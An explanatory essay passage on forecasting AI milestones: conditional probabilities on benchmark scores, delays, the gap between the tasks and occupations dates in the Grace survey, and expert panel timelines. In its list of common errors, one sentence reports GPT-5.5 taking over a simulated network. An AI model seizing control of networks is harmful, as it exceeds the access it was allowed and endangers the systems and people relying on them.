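Learning that a system has reached the score raises the forecast from 12.5 to 20 percent, and learning for certain that no system will reach it lowers the forecast to 5 percent. If both conditional chances were 10 percent, the forecast would be 10 percent whatever happened on the test. The score is useful only to the extent that the two chances differ, so a forecaster who can't defend a difference has no reason to mention the score.

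Researchers have collected a few real estimates of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that AI progress will soon speed up enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent if they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month.

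The 18 percent seems to be the superforecasters' figure. If so, the formula limits what else they can consistently believe. They can't give the milestone more than a 44 percent chance, because 18 percent of anything higher already exceeds their 8 percent total. If they gave it 30 percent, their estimate without the milestone would be about 3.7 percent, and the milestone would multiply the risk nearly fivefold. Few intelligence scores have anything like that support. (Group medians need not obey the formula exactly, so this is a rough check.)

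Metaculus asks some conditional questions directly, including how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI. Its forecasters expect 7.4 percent a year and give only a one-in-four chance to more than 11.6 percent. They therefore put a low probability on growth reaching Cotra's threshold of 20 to 30 percent within five years of AGI, though only 35 people answered.

### Adding a delay

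The first calculation assumed that the outcome could follow the score at once. To allow for a delay, a forecaster needs the chance of the score by several dates. These are illustrative too:

| By the end of | Chance that some system has got the score |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2033 | 70% |
| 2036 | 80% |

If the outcome takes two years to follow the score, a score in 2029 comes too late to cause it by the end of 2030. Only the 25 percent chance of a score by 2028 counts, and the forecast falls from 12.5 percent to 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75, or 8.75 percent.

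The median date also depends on how often the outcome follows the score. If the outcome always follows exactly five years after the score and never happens otherwise, its median date is 2035. If it follows only five times in eight, with the same delay, its median date is 2041, five years after the chance of the score reaches 80 percent in 2036. If it follows less than half the time, its chance never reaches 50 percent and it has no median date. One in five is well below half, so the forecast may have to be a probability by a given year.

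Adding the median delay between a score and an outcome to the score's median date is safe only if the delay is fixed. Suppose the score has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and otherwise arrives in 2040, and the delay has a 60 percent chance of being one year and is otherwise 15 years. The medians are 2027 and one year, which add up to 2028. But if the score date and the delay are independent, the chance of an early score followed by a short delay is only 36 percent, and the probability of the outcome doesn't pass 50 percent until 2041.

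Adding Metaculus forecasts together can give odd results. In the second half of 2026, its forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after that. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the November 2030 date they then gave for general AI. It would be strange for superintelligence to arrive first, but different people answered the questions, medians can't simply be added, and a superintelligence might lack the robotic ability to build a model car, which the general AI question requires.

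### Two dates from one survey

Converting one forecast into another by intuition can lead readers astray. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence exists when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2047 for the first milestone and 2116 for the second.

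Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so a delay between invention and use should not explain the gap between the two dates. The instruction contradicts Sarma and colleagues' statement that the later date requires economic deployment.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reproduces the original method and finds a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2051. The chance is therefore under 20 percent by 2047, when the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50 percent. By the conversion formula, the survey answers imply that the chance of full automation given high-level machine intelligence is at most 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40 percent. That chance should be close to 100 percent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that did every task better would seem able to do every job.

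In all three surveys by Grace and colleagues, respondents forecast the automation of all occupations more than sixty years later than the automation of all tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The two questions went to different groups, and only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first considered four jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

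The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of arriving put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those asked for the chance that it would arrive by a given year put it 34 years away.

Adamczewski treats the tasks and occupations questions as two versions of one question and combines the answers, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Nobody answered the combined question, and 2073 is a compromise that might satisfy neither group. But a combined forecast is harder to quote selectively than two separate ones. Adamczewski checked seven articles that cited the survey's dates, and six gave only the earlier date.

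The survey is also becoming outdated. Its respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, one such problem, within three years. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon".

A smaller panel has answered a more carefully worded question since then. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. A panel can't be retired like a benchmark, but people are then forecasting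 its vote. A system that met the definition at five times a worker's wage might also replace very few workers.

In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such a vote before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it happens. The overall median is later because it includes the chance that the vote doesn't happen. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent. The experts gave conditional chances of 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so interpolating puts the overall median around 2057.

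### Common errors

- Reading a passed test as the outcome. The forecasters in the 2025 survey were close on most of the AI benchmarks, but they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. A correct forecast of scores had not given them a correct forecast of sales.
- Reading a failed test as safety. In the illustrative example, a fifth of the total risk (2.5 of 12.5 points) comes from futures in which no system gets the score. GPT-5.5 took over a simulated network with less than 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3.
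- Treating an unpublished score as a low one. Some forecasters in the same survey expected companies to be reluctant to report high marks on Cybench, a hacking test. The median forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82. Companies did publish this time, but a question that depends on published scores is always partly about what companies choose to publish.
- Assuming that one abbreviation means one event. The 2025 forecasters gave 2030 as their median for high-level machine intelligence. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines this as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, while Epoch AI describes the same answers as covering every task, apparently including robotics.
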